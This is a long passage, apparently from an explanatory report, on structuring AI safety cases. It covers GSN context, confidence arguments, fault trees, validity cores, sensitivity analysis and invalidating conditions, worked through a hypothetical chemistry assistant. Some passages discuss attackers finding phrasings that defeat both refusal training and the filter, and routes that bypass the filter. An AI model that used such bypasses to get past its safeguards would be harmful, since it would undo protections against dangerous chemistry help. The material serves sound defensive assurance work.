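To illustrate the remedy, Graydon reworked an example from Hawkins and colleagues about a hypothetical insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Goals beneath it address five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the materials. The original has four context elements at the top, and Graydon changes how the information in each one is treated.

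| Original context element | What Hawkins and colleagues want a separate argument to show | What Graydon puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Pump design documentation | The documentation is accurate | "Insulin pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers |
| List of credible hazards | The list is complete and correct | "Identified credible hazards" means those in the hazard log; a new goal states that the log contains all credible hazards |
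| Details of patient types and usage environments | The details are accurate | "Routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for conditions listed in treatment guidelines |
| Definition of "adequately safe" and "routine use" | The definitions suit the claim | "Adequately safe" has the meaning given in a named standard or guidance document |

The new goal about the hazard log is the most important change. Managing all five hazards in the log shows that the pump's makers have managed every credible hazard only if the log is complete. In the original diagram, completeness is only implied, because the log is attached as context. Graydon's version makes it a separate goal next to the five hazards, and it needs evidence just as they do, so Reviewer A can no longer mistake it for an explanation. Graydon puts the goal beside the one step that uses it because a premise that applies to a whole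 region of the argument is harder to review and to change later.

The reworked diagram deals less well with whether the pump matches its documentation. Hawkins and colleagues require an argument that the document faithfully represents the pump. Graydon's definition refers to the device in the document "as shipped to wholesalers", so the claim is clearly about the real product. But no goal in the part of the argument that he shows states that the shipped product matches the document. The evidence for each of the five hazards would have to concern the shipped pump, and a reviewer might not think to check whether it does.

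A similar gap would be serious for an AI system. A developer could clearly define "the assistant" as model version 2.1 with the filter and account check, as available to students today. But if the testers used an earlier snapshot of the model, the tests support a claim about today's assistant only if the two behave alike, which the definition doesn't establish. The developer should add a goal stating that they do, as Graydon does for the hazard log.

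### Implicit claims and a separate confidence argument

Graydon himself took a different approach in the 2011 paper, which he wrote with three others. They let context carry implicit claims, but require a defence of those claims elsewhere. They divide the safety case into a safety argument, which explains how the makers have reduced each risk, and a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. The two are linked by assurance claim points, small black squares on lines in the diagram that refer the reader to the relevant parts of the confidence argument.

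A square can mark three kinds of assertion: that the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one, that a piece of evidence is good enough for its purpose, or that a piece of context is appropriate. For context, the method also calls for an argument that it is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws. Graydon later analysed the method and concluded that attaching context this way makes two claims, that the thing is what its name suggests and that it has every property the argument needs.

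The defence of the pump's design documentation shows how much work this can involve. The makers ask whether the word processor might have corrupted the document, and answer that there are no field reports of defects in the program and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a discrepancy. They also ask whether patients might alter their pumps, and answer that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's internal checks would probably detect it. The second answer is somewhat weak, since an absence of reports is poor evidence if nobody was looking for tampering, but readers can at least see it and object.

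Hawkins and colleagues call a gap in knowledge of this kind an assurance deficit. They expect some deficits to remain in any safety case, and want the effort put into each to reflect the risk it creates. The makers can address a deficit by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, adding an independent source of evidence, or gathering more evidence for the confidence argument. Defending every assertion in a very large safety case may be impractical, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest giving priority to those connected with the largest reductions in risk. This is sensible, but any context element the makers leave undefended will again contain claims that nobody has checked.

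The method is well suited to recording the conditions that a test result depends on. Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which software testing can mislead, such as poor coverage, testers not following the procedure, and testers unknowingly testing a different version. For the chemistry assistant, a square at the test report could link to a separate argument that the testers used version 2.1, that their 4,000 requests resemble real ones, and that the two chemists judged the answers correctly. All three are dependencies, but writing them into the main argument would make it longer and harder to follow, which the separation is meant to prevent.

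The drawback is that an engineer has to look in two places. Someone who checks only the safety argument before changing the test set will miss the condition that its requests resemble real ones. Graydon's version puts the most important premise in the main argument, where it is harder to miss. He keeps the confidence argument for matters such as the origin of a fault tree, but removes context from it because a definition needs no proof. A developer could reasonably adopt both ideas, stating premises about the system as goals in the main argument and putting test conditions in the confidence argument.

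Neither paper reports testing its method on reviewers, for example to see whether they find more errors. Hawkins and colleagues report "preliminary experience" of clearer and smaller safety arguments, and Graydon reworks one example.

### Standards since 2014

Graydon admitted that his proposal would fail if people chose not to adopt it. He looked for uses of context that it couldn't accommodate and found none, but he had very few published safety arguments to examine. He therefore published the idea so that the people who write safety arguments could judge it.

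GSN's maintainers have not clearly followed him. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), version 3 made assurance claim points part of the standard notation. Authors can now attach these points to context elements as well as to the lines leading to those elements, and the accompanying insulin pump diagram has two points for each of its four context elements. An assurance claim point would have little purpose on a context element that contained only a definition.

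The 2021 standard still allows two kinds of context, a reference to a document and a short explanatory statement. In one of its examples, the main claim is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate at a particular plant. Context elements called "Press Design", "Press Operation" and "CCC Whatford Plant" are attached to the claim, and a reader could interpret each in any of Graydon's three ways. The standard deliberately leaves "acceptably safe" undefined, because the argument below the claim is supposed to give the phrase its meaning. Graydon would define such a phrase at the start. An introduction to GSN on SCSC's website gives "the assumed operational role" as an example of context, although GSN has a separate element for assumptions.

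Software developers have had to face the ambiguity more directly, because a computer can't store an element without a type. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common data format that lets programs exchange safety arguments written in different notations. It comes from the Object Management Group (OMG), which publishes standards for software. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* sets out how to translate one into the other:

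- A goal becomes a claim.
- An assumption becomes a claim with the label "assumed".
- A justification becomes a claim with the label "axiomatic", which means that its author treats it as needing no further support.
- A solution becomes a reference to an artefact, such as a test report.
- Explanatory context becomes an axiomatic claim, and referential context a reference to an artefact.

So the translation turns a context element that defines "harmful request" into a claim, even though a definition can't be true or false. It also labels the element axiomatic, so if the developer has included a premise there, such as that the filter reads every answer in full, it marks that premise as needing no support. The published program code doesn't quite match the explanation, because it sets the label for assumptions and justifications but not for context. Two tools could therefore treat the same element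 differently.

Graydon's idea has had more success in a proposed revision of SACM. OMG's *Argument Context*, a draft section for version 2.4, cites his paper and adopts the form, the scope and most of the other rules. A phrase receives an explication, and context is no longer a kind of claim. The draft even uses an insulin pump as an example, defining "routine" as use in compliance with the user guide. But it also lets an author leave the explication empty and point to a document as the context for interpreting the phrase. This brings back much of the third reading. The reader knows which phrase the document is supposed to clarify, but still has to guess which part of the document clarifies it.

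The draft belongs to an informative chapter, so tools wouldn't have to follow it to comply. The revision was still in progress in June 2026, when OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2026) scheduled a three-hour session on the remaining issues. Twelve years after Graydon's paper, a weaker version of the substitution rule has reached a draft of one standard.

### Other notations and AI safety cases

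Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the other popular way of drawing safety arguments, has no context element, so Graydon excludes it from his proposal, along with arguments in plain text or tables. In CAE, an author can attach a side-claim to a step of reasoning, stating a condition that must be true for the step to work. In the filter calculation, the side-claim would be that the 90% success rate applies to the harmful answers that get past the model's refusal training. Those answers may well be subtler than the average harmful text, and so harder for the filter to recognise. A side-claim is a claim like any other, so a reviewer has no reason to mistake it for a definition.

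Assurance 2.0, a later development of this approach by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter about the steps. The supporting claims and the side-claim together should guarantee the conclusion as far as possible. This forces the author to state more of the dependencies, but it also makes the argument longer. For AI systems it may only move the doubt, because someone still has to judge whether a test with 4,000 requests supports a side-claim about millions of future ones.

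Most AI developers publish their safety arguments as prose, where Graydon's rules don't strictly apply, but substitution is just as useful there. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of an absolute claim that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved business settings. "Approved business settings" needs a definition, perhaps a numbered list. Whether customers use the system only in those settings is a separate matter. The claim can be true even if they don't, but a developer who concludes that the actual deployment is safe needs evidence of how customers behave, or an explicit assumption about it. The marginal claim, that the new system is at least as safe as the previous version, needs a definition of "the previous version". It could mean the earlier model alone or the earlier model with its filter, and a new system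 might be safer than the model alone but more dangerous than the model with its filter.

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which lists both a parameter count and a monitor in its system specification, would benefit in a similar way. The specification can define "the system". If the argument also needs the monitor to be running, the developer should state that as a claim beside the step that uses it. The parameter count can stay in the specification, where nobody will mistake it for a premise.

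A safety case that begins with the design, as Feakins and colleagues want, would need especially careful definitions. "The assistant" first means a plan, then a model in training, and finally a service that students use. The sentence "the assistant declines requests for toxic gases" can stay in the argument throughout, even though what "the assistant" refers to changes and the evidence from one stage becomes less relevant to the next. Graydon's rules require a new explication for each change of meaning, which gives reviewers an occasion to ask whether the old evidence still applies.

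Whatever notation they use, authors can only record the dependencies they have noticed. Suppose the chemistry assistant's filter and account check both rely on the same login service, and both let everything through when it fails. The developer might write a careful goal about each and never mention the service, so the diagram would show two independent protections even though a single fault could disable both. Hawkins and colleagues recommend examining whether separate lines of argument share a weakness, but someone still has to find that weakness by examining the system itself.

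## The view that dependencies should be calculated from a model of the system

An engineer can find a weakness like the shared login service by building a model of the system and calculating which parts the safety claim depends on. The model is a simplified description of how the parts connect and how often each one fails. Some engineers would derive the whole list of dependencies from such a model. People who write the list from judgement record the parts that come to mind, and they often miss a fault that disables two safeguards at once. A colleague who disagrees with a calculation can also change a number and rerun it.

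The case for calculating dependencies is strongest for systems that change. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat) points out that developers often change a system years after its release, when it is hard to tell which parts of the safety argument the change affects. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) criticises traceability tables, which link each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it. Engineers compile these tables by hand or with language-processing software, and the paper calls both methods inaccurate but gives no error rates.

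### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and branches down to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must happen together, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The failures at the bottom are called basic events. A cut set is a group of basic events that together make the top event certain. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event leaves a group that is no longer a cut set.

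For the chemistry assistant, the top event is that a harmful request receives a harmful answer. An AND gate below it has three branches: the model complies, the output filter lets the answer through, and the account check lets the sender in. Suppose that refusal training fails on 2% of harmful requests, the filter misses 5% of harmful answers, and the check lets through 20% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the probability of another, the share of harmful requests that succeed is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, which is far below the claimed limit of 0.5%.

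The shared login service changes the tree. The branches for the filter and the check each get an OR gate, because either safeguard can fail through its own error or because of an outage. The tree then has two minimal cut sets:

- the model complies, the filter misjudges the answer, and the check misjudges the sender;
- the model complies, and the login service is down.

During an outage, only the refusal training stops harmful requests. If the service is down 1% of the time, the overall success rate of these requests is 0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.04%, about twice the rate when the service is up. The yearly average is still within the limit, but 2% of harmful requests succeed during an outage. "The login service is running" therefore belongs on the list of dependencies, even though the service would not usually be called a safeguard.

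Jaradat and colleagues work through a larger tree for the brakes of a hypothetical aircraft, in which two computer channels calculate the braking commands. The top event is the loss of these commands, and the tree has ten minimal cut sets. Eight are pairs of events, such as an electronics failure in both channels. The other two are single events that the second channel does not protect against: a monitor wrongly reports a failure, or a switch sticks in an intermediate position.

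### Inductive validity cores

A person still has to draw a fault tree and judge which events belong in it. For software, a program can do more of the analysis. A model checker takes a formal model, which is a mathematical description of how a system can behave, and tries to prove that a property holds in every state the system can reach. If the property is false, the tool can usually produce a counterexample, but if the proof succeeds, most tools report only that it succeeded. Ghassabani and colleagues also wanted an explanation of why the property holds.

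An inductive validity core is a subset of the model's statements from which a given property can still be proved. If the starting conditions I and the statements T together prove the property P, then a subset S of T is a validity core if I and S also prove P. The core is minimal if no smaller subset of S, together with I, proves P.

Their introductory example is a program that keeps a running total. At each step, it applies some function f to a new number and the previous total, then adds the absolute value of the result to the total. The total can never be negative, whatever f is, so the minimal core leaves f out. A conventional tool that traces which variables feed into which would keep f, because changing f changes the total. But changing f doesn't change the reason for believing that the total is never negative, so by the working test f is only a description.

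The simplest way to find a minimal core is to remove one statement, try the proof again, put the statement back if the proof fails, and move on to the next. When Ghassabani and colleagues tried this on 476 models, it didn't finish within an hour on 19 of them. They also built a faster method, which uses the proving software's record of which statements the proof needed. With the quickest of four such programs, this added 17% to the proof time on average. The resulting cores were on average about 21% larger than minimal ones, and in the worst case 725% larger. Tracing variables produced sets about five times the size of the cores.

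A calculated list, or core, can contain items that the claim doesn't depend on, and there is no easy way to rule this out. Ghassabani and colleagues proved that checking whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking itself, so for many kinds of model, no program can always settle the question. *ProofPulse* (2026) describes a tool that does a similar analysis for programs in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. Shrinking the cores removed some false dependencies, reducing the count from 24 to 21 for one type of statement. A calculated list can also omit real dependencies. The *ProofPulse* tool always reports certain hints given to the proving software as unused, even when the proof fails without them.

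One property can have several minimal cores. *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, by Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, gives the example of a switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends below a set altitude. The switch reads two altimeters and turns the device on if either shows a low altitude. The property to be proved is that the device is on when both altimeters show a low altitude. Either altimeter is enough for the proof, so there are two minimal cores, one for each altimeter. An engineer who saw only one core would think that its altimeter was indispensable and the other irrelevant.

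In 2016, Murugesan and colleagues proposed sorting a model's elements by how many minimal cores they appear in. A poster by Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, *Inductive Validity Cores for Formal Verification*, defines three groups: elements in every core (MUST), elements in some but not all (MAY), and elements in none (irrelevant). Of the eight statements in the altitude switch model, three are in both cores, two are in only one, and three are in neither. The irrelevant statements concern readings above the threshold, which matter only for turning the device off.

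The sorting is useful when someone changes the system. Ghassabani (2018), in *Inductive Validity Cores*, explains that if one core avoids the changed elements, the old proof still holds and nobody needs to repeat the verification. If the MUST group is empty, the system meets the requirement in more than one way, as one would expect of a fault-tolerant design. Finding all the minimal cores took on average about 1.6 times as long as finding one, so it is often practical to find them all.

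### Minimal sufficient sets for the chemistry assistant

Nobody can describe a language model's behaviour in a few equations, so validity cores are better suited to the software around it. The developer of the chemistry assistant might want to prove that students see only answers that the filter has approved. This follows if the filter forwards only approved answers and either the model's server sends its answers only to the filter or the student's screen accepts text only from the filter. The forwarding rule is in both validity cores, and each of the other two rules is in one.

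The same sorting works for the claim that at most 0.5% of harmful requests receive a harmful answer, although this claim needs measured rates instead of a proof. A minimal sufficient set is a set of components that supports the claim but would no longer support it if any one were removed. A set supports this claim if the calculated rate of harmful answers is at most 0.5%. The table gives this rate for every combination of safeguards, first assuming that they fail independently and then assuming that the filter misses 60% of the harmful answers that get past refusal training.

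| Safeguards in place | Independent failures | Filter misses 60% of what refusal training misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 2% | 2% |
| Filter | 5% | 5% |
| Account check | 20% | 20% |
| Refusal training and filter | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Refusal training and check | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Filter and check | 1% | 1% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.24% |

If failures are independent, the claim has two minimal sufficient sets: refusal training with the filter, and refusal training with the account check. Refusal training is in both sets, so the claim doesn't hold without it. The filter and the account check are in one set each, so the claim still holds if the developer loses either of them, but not both at once. The servers' cloud region is in neither set, so it remains part of the system's description rather than a dependency.

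The same result can be stated as cut sets, with the loss of a whole component as a basic event and a rate above 0.5% as the top event. The minimal cut sets are then refusal training alone, and the filter and the check together. Engineers who want to know which components they may switch off will probably find this version easier to use.

Small errors in the rates can change how the components are sorted. Refusal training and the check together give a failure rate of 0.4%, but if refusal training actually failed on 2.6% of harmful requests, the combined rate would be 0.52%. The pair would then no longer be sufficient, and the filter would be as indispensable as refusal training. A developer who records these sets should also record the rates used to calculate them and how certain those rates are.

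### When safeguards fail together

The filter may well miss the same things as the refusal training. A student could disguise a request for a toxic gas as a translation exercise, and the disguise that fools the model might also carry over into the answer and fool the filter. The two safeguards could also share blind spots because the developer trained both on the same examples.

If the filter misses 60% of what refusal training misses, the two together let through 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2% of harmful requests, which is more than twice the limit. Refusal training with the account check still gives 0.4%, provided that those two fail independently. That pair is now the only minimal sufficient set, so the account check has become indispensable, although nobody has changed the system. Independence was also a dependency, but an inventory of parts wouldn't include it because it isn't a component.

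Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because testers would measure 2% and 5% in both columns of the table. The filter can still miss 5% of harmful answers overall because the answers that get past both safeguards account for only 1.2 of those 5 percentage points. The other 3.8 points are answers that the model would have declined to write.

They can find out by running the filter on the answers that refusal training fails to prevent. In a test with 4,000 harmful requests, refusal training fails on about 80. The filter should miss about 4 of those answers if the two safeguards fail independently, but about 48 if they share a weakness as severe as the one in the table. Eighty answers are plenty to tell these cases apart.

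Refusal training and the filter together are enough to support the claim as long as the filter misses at most 25% of the harmful answers that get past refusal training, since 2% × 25% = 0.5%. This condition is a better entry for the record than "failures are independent" because it is easier to test and allows for the modest overlap in failures that any two safeguards probably have.

The second column also shows a weakness in the sorting. The filter is no longer in any minimal sufficient set, so it is grouped with the cloud region. Yet removing the filter would raise the rate from 0.24% to 0.4% and use up most of the remaining margin, while moving the servers would have no effect. The filter is still a dependency by the working test, because the claim would lose some support without it. The developer therefore also needs to know how much each part contributes.

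### Importance and sensitivity

Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the derivative of the overall failure probability with respect to the failure probability of one component. In other words, it is how fast the overall rate rises as that component gets worse. With independent failures, the overall rate for the chemistry assistant is the product of the three safeguards' rates, so the importance of each safeguard is the product of the other two rates:

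- refusal training: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01
- filter: 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004
- account check: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

If refusal training gets worse by one percentage point, the overall rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. The cloud region has an importance of zero. In this example, each safeguard's importance also equals the overall rate without it. Refusal training has an importance of 0.01, so the overall rate without it would be 1%, and it is the only safeguard whose loss would break the 0.5% limit.

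A safeguard's own failure rate doesn't affect its importance. The account check fails far more often than the other two safeguards, but it is the least important because it matters only in the rare cases where both of the others have failed. An engineer who always repaired the least reliable part first would start in the wrong place, unless that part were much easier to improve.

Jaradat and colleagues calculate how much worse one component can get before the system misses its target. They divide the largest tolerable increase in a component's failure rate by its current rate, and the component with the lowest result is the most sensitive. For the chemistry assistant, the failure rate of refusal training can rise from 2% to 50% before the overall rate reaches 0.5%, so its sensitivity is (50 − 2) / 2 = 24. Neither the filter nor the check can break the claim alone, because the overall rate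 would be only 0.4% if the filter let everything through and 0.1% if the check did.

These margins shrink if the filter misses 60% of what refusal training misses. Refusal training's failure rate can then rise only to about 4.2% before the claim breaks, and the account check, which previously couldn't break the claim, breaks it at a failure rate of about 42%. The check's importance rises from 0.001 to 0.012, three times that of the filter. A developer who had assumed independence would have been reassured by a 50% limit for refusal training, about twelve times the real one.

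In the aircraft example, the braking commands may fail at most 33 times per million flights, and Jaradat and colleagues assume a current rate of 1.5. The two most sensitive events are the monitor's false report and the stuck switch, the only two that could cause a failure alone. Each has a probability of less than one per million. An electronics failure in one channel is nearly 200 times as likely as a false report, but its probability could rise roughly a thousandfold before the system missed its target, because the other channel can take over.

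They record each result in a safety contract, which consists of a guarantee and the assumptions behind it. For the chemistry assistant's refusal training, a contract in the same form would contain:

- Guarantee: at most 0.5% of harmful requests receive a harmful answer.
- Only the failure rate of refusal training rises.
- It rises to no more than 50%.
- Its failures remain independent of those of the filter and the account check.
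- The logic of the fault tree remains the same.

The first assumption is easy to violate. If the failure rates rise to 10% for refusal training, 15% for the filter and 40% for the check, no single change would break the claim, but together they would, because the combined failure rate would be 0.6%. The last two assumptions are in the template that Jaradat and colleagues use for every contract, so a developer who follows it has to write down the independence assumption each time and might ask whether it is true.

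The paper's sample contract contains a small error. It allows the probability of a false report to increase by up to 32.3 per million, but in the paper's results, 32.3 is the highest tolerable total and 31.5 is the highest tolerable increase. Using the full allowance would raise the loss of braking commands to about 33.8 per million flights, just over the limit. Such a record should therefore state whether a limit applies to a rate or to its increase.

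In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate (2017) later extended the technique to cover several changes at once. They divide the spare margin among all the events in the tree, then try three replacement power supplies in both channels. The existing power supply fails 67.5 times per million.

| Failures of the new supply, per million | Loss of braking commands, per million | Result |
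|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 | The contracts for the individual channels still hold; only descriptions in the safety argument need updating |
| 5,000 | 28.1 | A contract higher in the tree, for the loss of both channels, contains the change |
| 6,000 | 39.4 | The system misses its target and needs major changes |

Before anyone installs the part, an engineer can use this to see how far up the safety argument the change reaches. But the calculation multiplies the failure probabilities of the two supplies as if they were independent, even though both would be the same new model and a single design defect could disable them together. The aircraft is also hypothetical, so the example demonstrates the method but isn't evidence that contracts help engineers make better decisions.

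### The Composable Assurance Framework

AI developers change their systems far more often than aircraft manufacturers do, and few would redo these calculations by hand each time. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes building the calculation into the automated process that trains, tests and releases a model. The basic unit of this Composable Assurance Framework is a machine-readable assertion with six parts: the name of a safety property, a description for human readers, the metric, the measured value, the evidence, and the context in which the value applies.

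The evidence includes a cryptographic hash of the model or dataset, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Nobody can therefore carry an assertion about version 2.1 of a model over to version 2.2 unnoticed. The context holds conditions such as the test dataset and software library version, so it is a natural place to record the test conditions that a result depends on.

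Three kinds of rule determine what happens to assertions as the developer processes and combines these artefacts:

- Propagation rules carry an assertion through a step such as training. "This dataset contains no personal information" becomes a measured score for how well the trained model resists attacks that reveal what was in its training data.
- Aggregation rules combine assertions about several components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, the pair might receive the lower score.
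- Dependency rules make one assertion conditional on others. A chatbot counts as truthful only if the developer has verified the accuracy of its documents and the performance of its search.

The assertions and the links between them form a graph. When a dataset changes, the software follows the links forward and rechecks only the assertions that depend on that dataset.

Zhao illustrates this with a retrieval chatbot, which looks up documents before it answers. Its knowledge base has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and the developer adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The propagation rule averages the two accuracies, weighted by the number of documents, and assigns 0.92 to the merged collection without a new test. Some weeks after release, automated monitoring finds that the rate of factual errors in the chatbot's answers has risen from 2% to 5%. Under the safety policy,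 the rate must stay below 3%, and a rate above 4% triggers a return to the previous version, so the software alerts the engineers and restores that version.

The case study shows that the rules can be written down and linked to an automatic decision. Zhao calls it a proof of concept. The study doesn't compare the calculated 0.92 with a fresh measurement or test whether the rollback would have protected anyone. The framework works best with measurable properties. For questions such as whether a system respects users' values, Zhao suggests adding signed approvals from human experts to the graph.

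The more serious difficulty is that the rules have dependencies of their own. The weighted average is correct for the documents as a whole, but it matches what users see only if the chatbot looks up old and new documents in proportion to their numbers. If 60% of the documents it looks up are new, their average accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86. Taking the lower of two robustness scores can overstate the combined system's robustness, although Zhao describes this rule as conservative. If the combined system is right only when both models are, and they fail on different inputs, its score could be as low as 0.4.

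The same would happen with the chemistry assistant. A rule that multiplied the three failure rates would give 0.02% after every update and would not detect that the filter missed 60% of what refusal training missed. The developer would need a separate assertion about how well the filter catches harmful answers from this model, with hashes of the model and the filter. Retraining either one would then invalidate the assertion, and somebody would have to run the filter on a new batch of about 80 answers.

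### Where the model and the system differ

The main objection to this approach is that its results hold only for the model used. In their paper on finding all minimal cores, Ghassabani and colleagues warn that "proved" systems can still fail because of incorrect assumptions about the environment, or errors in a requirement or its translation into logic. A property can also be true for trivial reasons. Suppose a modelling mistake meant that no student could log in. The tool could then prove that the filter withholds every harmful answer to a logged-in student, since there would be no such students. A validity core would help here, because an engineer would notice that it didn't include the filter.

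A model can also leave out facts about the system's surroundings. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) cites Zave and Jackson's formula S, K ⊢ R, which means that a system's specifications S and knowledge K about its surroundings must together be enough to satisfy a requirement R. For the chemistry assistant, K includes the 20% figure for the account check. If a website started selling student accounts, that figure would rise even though the system hadn't changed.

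Failure rates are less reliable for AI safeguards than for hardware such as power supplies, because people who want a harmful answer search for whatever gets past the safeguards and tell others about it. Suppose someone finds a phrasing that always defeats both refusal training and the filter, and that 10% of harmful requests soon use it. Even if the account check still stops 80% of those requests, 2% of all harmful requests succeed, which is four times the limit. The original failure rates would still be accurate for the requests that were tested, but not for this new mix of requests.

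Using minimal sets also assumes that adding a component never undermines the claim. This is always true in a formal model, where each extra statement can only rule out behaviour. In an AI system, an added component can weaken existing ones. For example, a new search tool might bring in text that the filter handles badly. The developer would then have to test the complete system as well as the smaller sets. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the system. If the whole model is entered as a single element, the calculation can't show which parts of the model the claim depends on.

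Supporters of calculation can reply that a list written from judgement also relies on a model, but an unwritten one. An author who presents the filter and the refusal training as two separate protections assumes some independence between them, just as an engineer does when multiplying their failure rates. The engineer's assumption is easier to see and change. In the running example, adding one column to the table showed that the check had become indispensable. The calculation also showed that the most useful thing to measure next was the filter's performance on answers that get past refusal training.

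This reply is convincing for everything in the model, but a calculation can't reveal a part that nobody entered. Suppose the developer launches a mobile app that connects students directly to the language model, bypassing the filter. The calculated rate will stay at 0.02% until someone redraws the tree. The kind of contract that Jaradat and colleagues propose states that its guarantee no longer applies once the tree's logic has changed, but somebody has to notice that the app changes that logic.

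## The view that documentation should say what would invalidate the claim

The developer of the chemistry assistant could have prepared for the mobile app with one sentence in its documentation: "The 0.5% claim loses its support if students can reach the model without going through the output filter." This is an invalidating condition, a circumstance written down in advance that would leave the claim unjustified if it occurred. The programmers who build the app may never have seen the fault tree, but they would see that this condition applies to their app.

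Listing what would invalidate a claim probably produces a different list from listing what it depends on, even though anyone can turn a dependency into an invalidating condition by negating it ("the output filter is running" becomes "the output filter has stopped"). People listing dependencies tend to go through the parts of the system, while people listing reasons to withdraw the claim are more likely to think of events outside it, such as a website that starts selling student accounts. Writing invalidating conditions also requires deciding how bad things must get, because "the filter works less well" is useless as a condition without a number, even though "the filter works well" may pass as a dependency.

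Deciding in advance also makes it harder to explain away bad news. An engineer who learns two days before a launch that the filter has got worse is under pressure to conclude that it doesn't matter. That conclusion is harder to defend if the company wrote six months earlier that this result would reopen the decision.

A list of conditions can also be short. When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, it noted that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Few engineers would reread that much before a routine change, but more might read one page of conditions.

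### Conditions for the chemistry assistant

The table turns some of the assistant's dependencies into conditions and adds how the developer would notice each one.

| Dependency | Invalidating condition | How the developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches most of what refusal training misses | The filter misses 12 or more of 80 harmful answers that got past refusal training | Monthly test |
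| Few harmful requests are in other languages | More than 7% of a month's harmful requests are in languages other than English | Monthly sample of requests |
| The account check turns away most harmful requests | Someone offers verified student accounts for sale | Weekly search of online marketplaces |
| Every answer passes through the filter | A student receives an answer for which the filter has no record | Automatic comparison of two logs |
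| The tests apply to the current model | The developer retrains or replaces the model | Step in the release procedure |

The number in the first row has to allow for chance. Even without the account check, the claim can still hold if the filter misses 20 of the 80 answers, or 25%. But a condition set at "more than 20" would trigger too late, because if the true share had just reached 25%, the test would still find 20 or fewer misses more than half the time. With a limit of 12, the test would fail to trigger the condition only about once in a hundred times. A working filter that misses 5% would cause a false alarm in fewer than one test in a thousand, so the stricter limit has almost no downside for the developer.

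### Indicators and change plans in other industries

Engineers of self-driving cars already work with limits of this kind. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators, measurements that a developer ties to particular claims in its safety case. When a measurement crosses its limit, the claim has lost support, even if nobody has been hurt. The monthly test with 80 answers would be one such indicator. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) proposes using these indicators for advanced AI and using software to link them to the written argument, so that a developer can see which claims to revise when a result changes.

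Documentation can instead list the changes that are permitted. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a fresh review. The developer of the chemistry assistant might list "adding phrases to the filter, provided that it then misses fewer than 12 of 80 answers".

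A developer may carry on as before if a change is missing from a list of invalidating conditions, but has to ask for a review if it is missing from a list of permitted changes. The mobile app would therefore have needed a review under a change control plan even if nobody had thought of apps when writing the plan. However, such a plan covers only what the manufacturer does deliberately. It gives no warning when a stranger starts selling student accounts, so a developer has reason to keep both lists.

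### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the 2025 Code of Practice that covers the most capable models, makes invalidating conditions a standard part of a safety document. A developer that signs it must write a Safety and Security Model Report before putting such a model on the market.

Under Measure 7.1, the developer should describe the model's architecture and training, its past and expected uses, the available versions and their different safeguards, and how the model is meant to behave. Under Measure 7.2, the developer should justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" in which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it reached its decision. The justification has to include safety margins that allow for things such as capability gains after the assessment and attackers disabling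 a safeguard. The difference between 12 and 20 missed answers is a margin of this kind.

This division nearly separates descriptions from dependencies. One exception is the system prompt, which belongs to the description under Measure 7.1 even though a prompt changed Claude Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers tenfold. A developer that relies on its prompt should therefore mention it again under Measure 7.2.

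The rule on late reports indicates that the drafters thought the invalidating conditions were among the most urgent parts of a developer's report. If the EU's AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with the justification, the invalidating conditions and any material changes in the risk landscape, but it can leave the description of the model for the full report.

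Measure 7.6 then requires an update whenever the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The European Commission's text gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the listed conditions has occurred.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed or will change materially, for example through further post-training (later training such as the kind that teaches refusals), additional tools, or more inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering).
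- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into other systems in new ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments cast doubt on the tests, or better tests have become available.

A search tool for the chemistry assistant would fall under the second of these, and the mobile app under the third. The last would apply if the developer learned that its harmful test requests had been on a public website. The developer's own list doesn't have to include any of these three examples.

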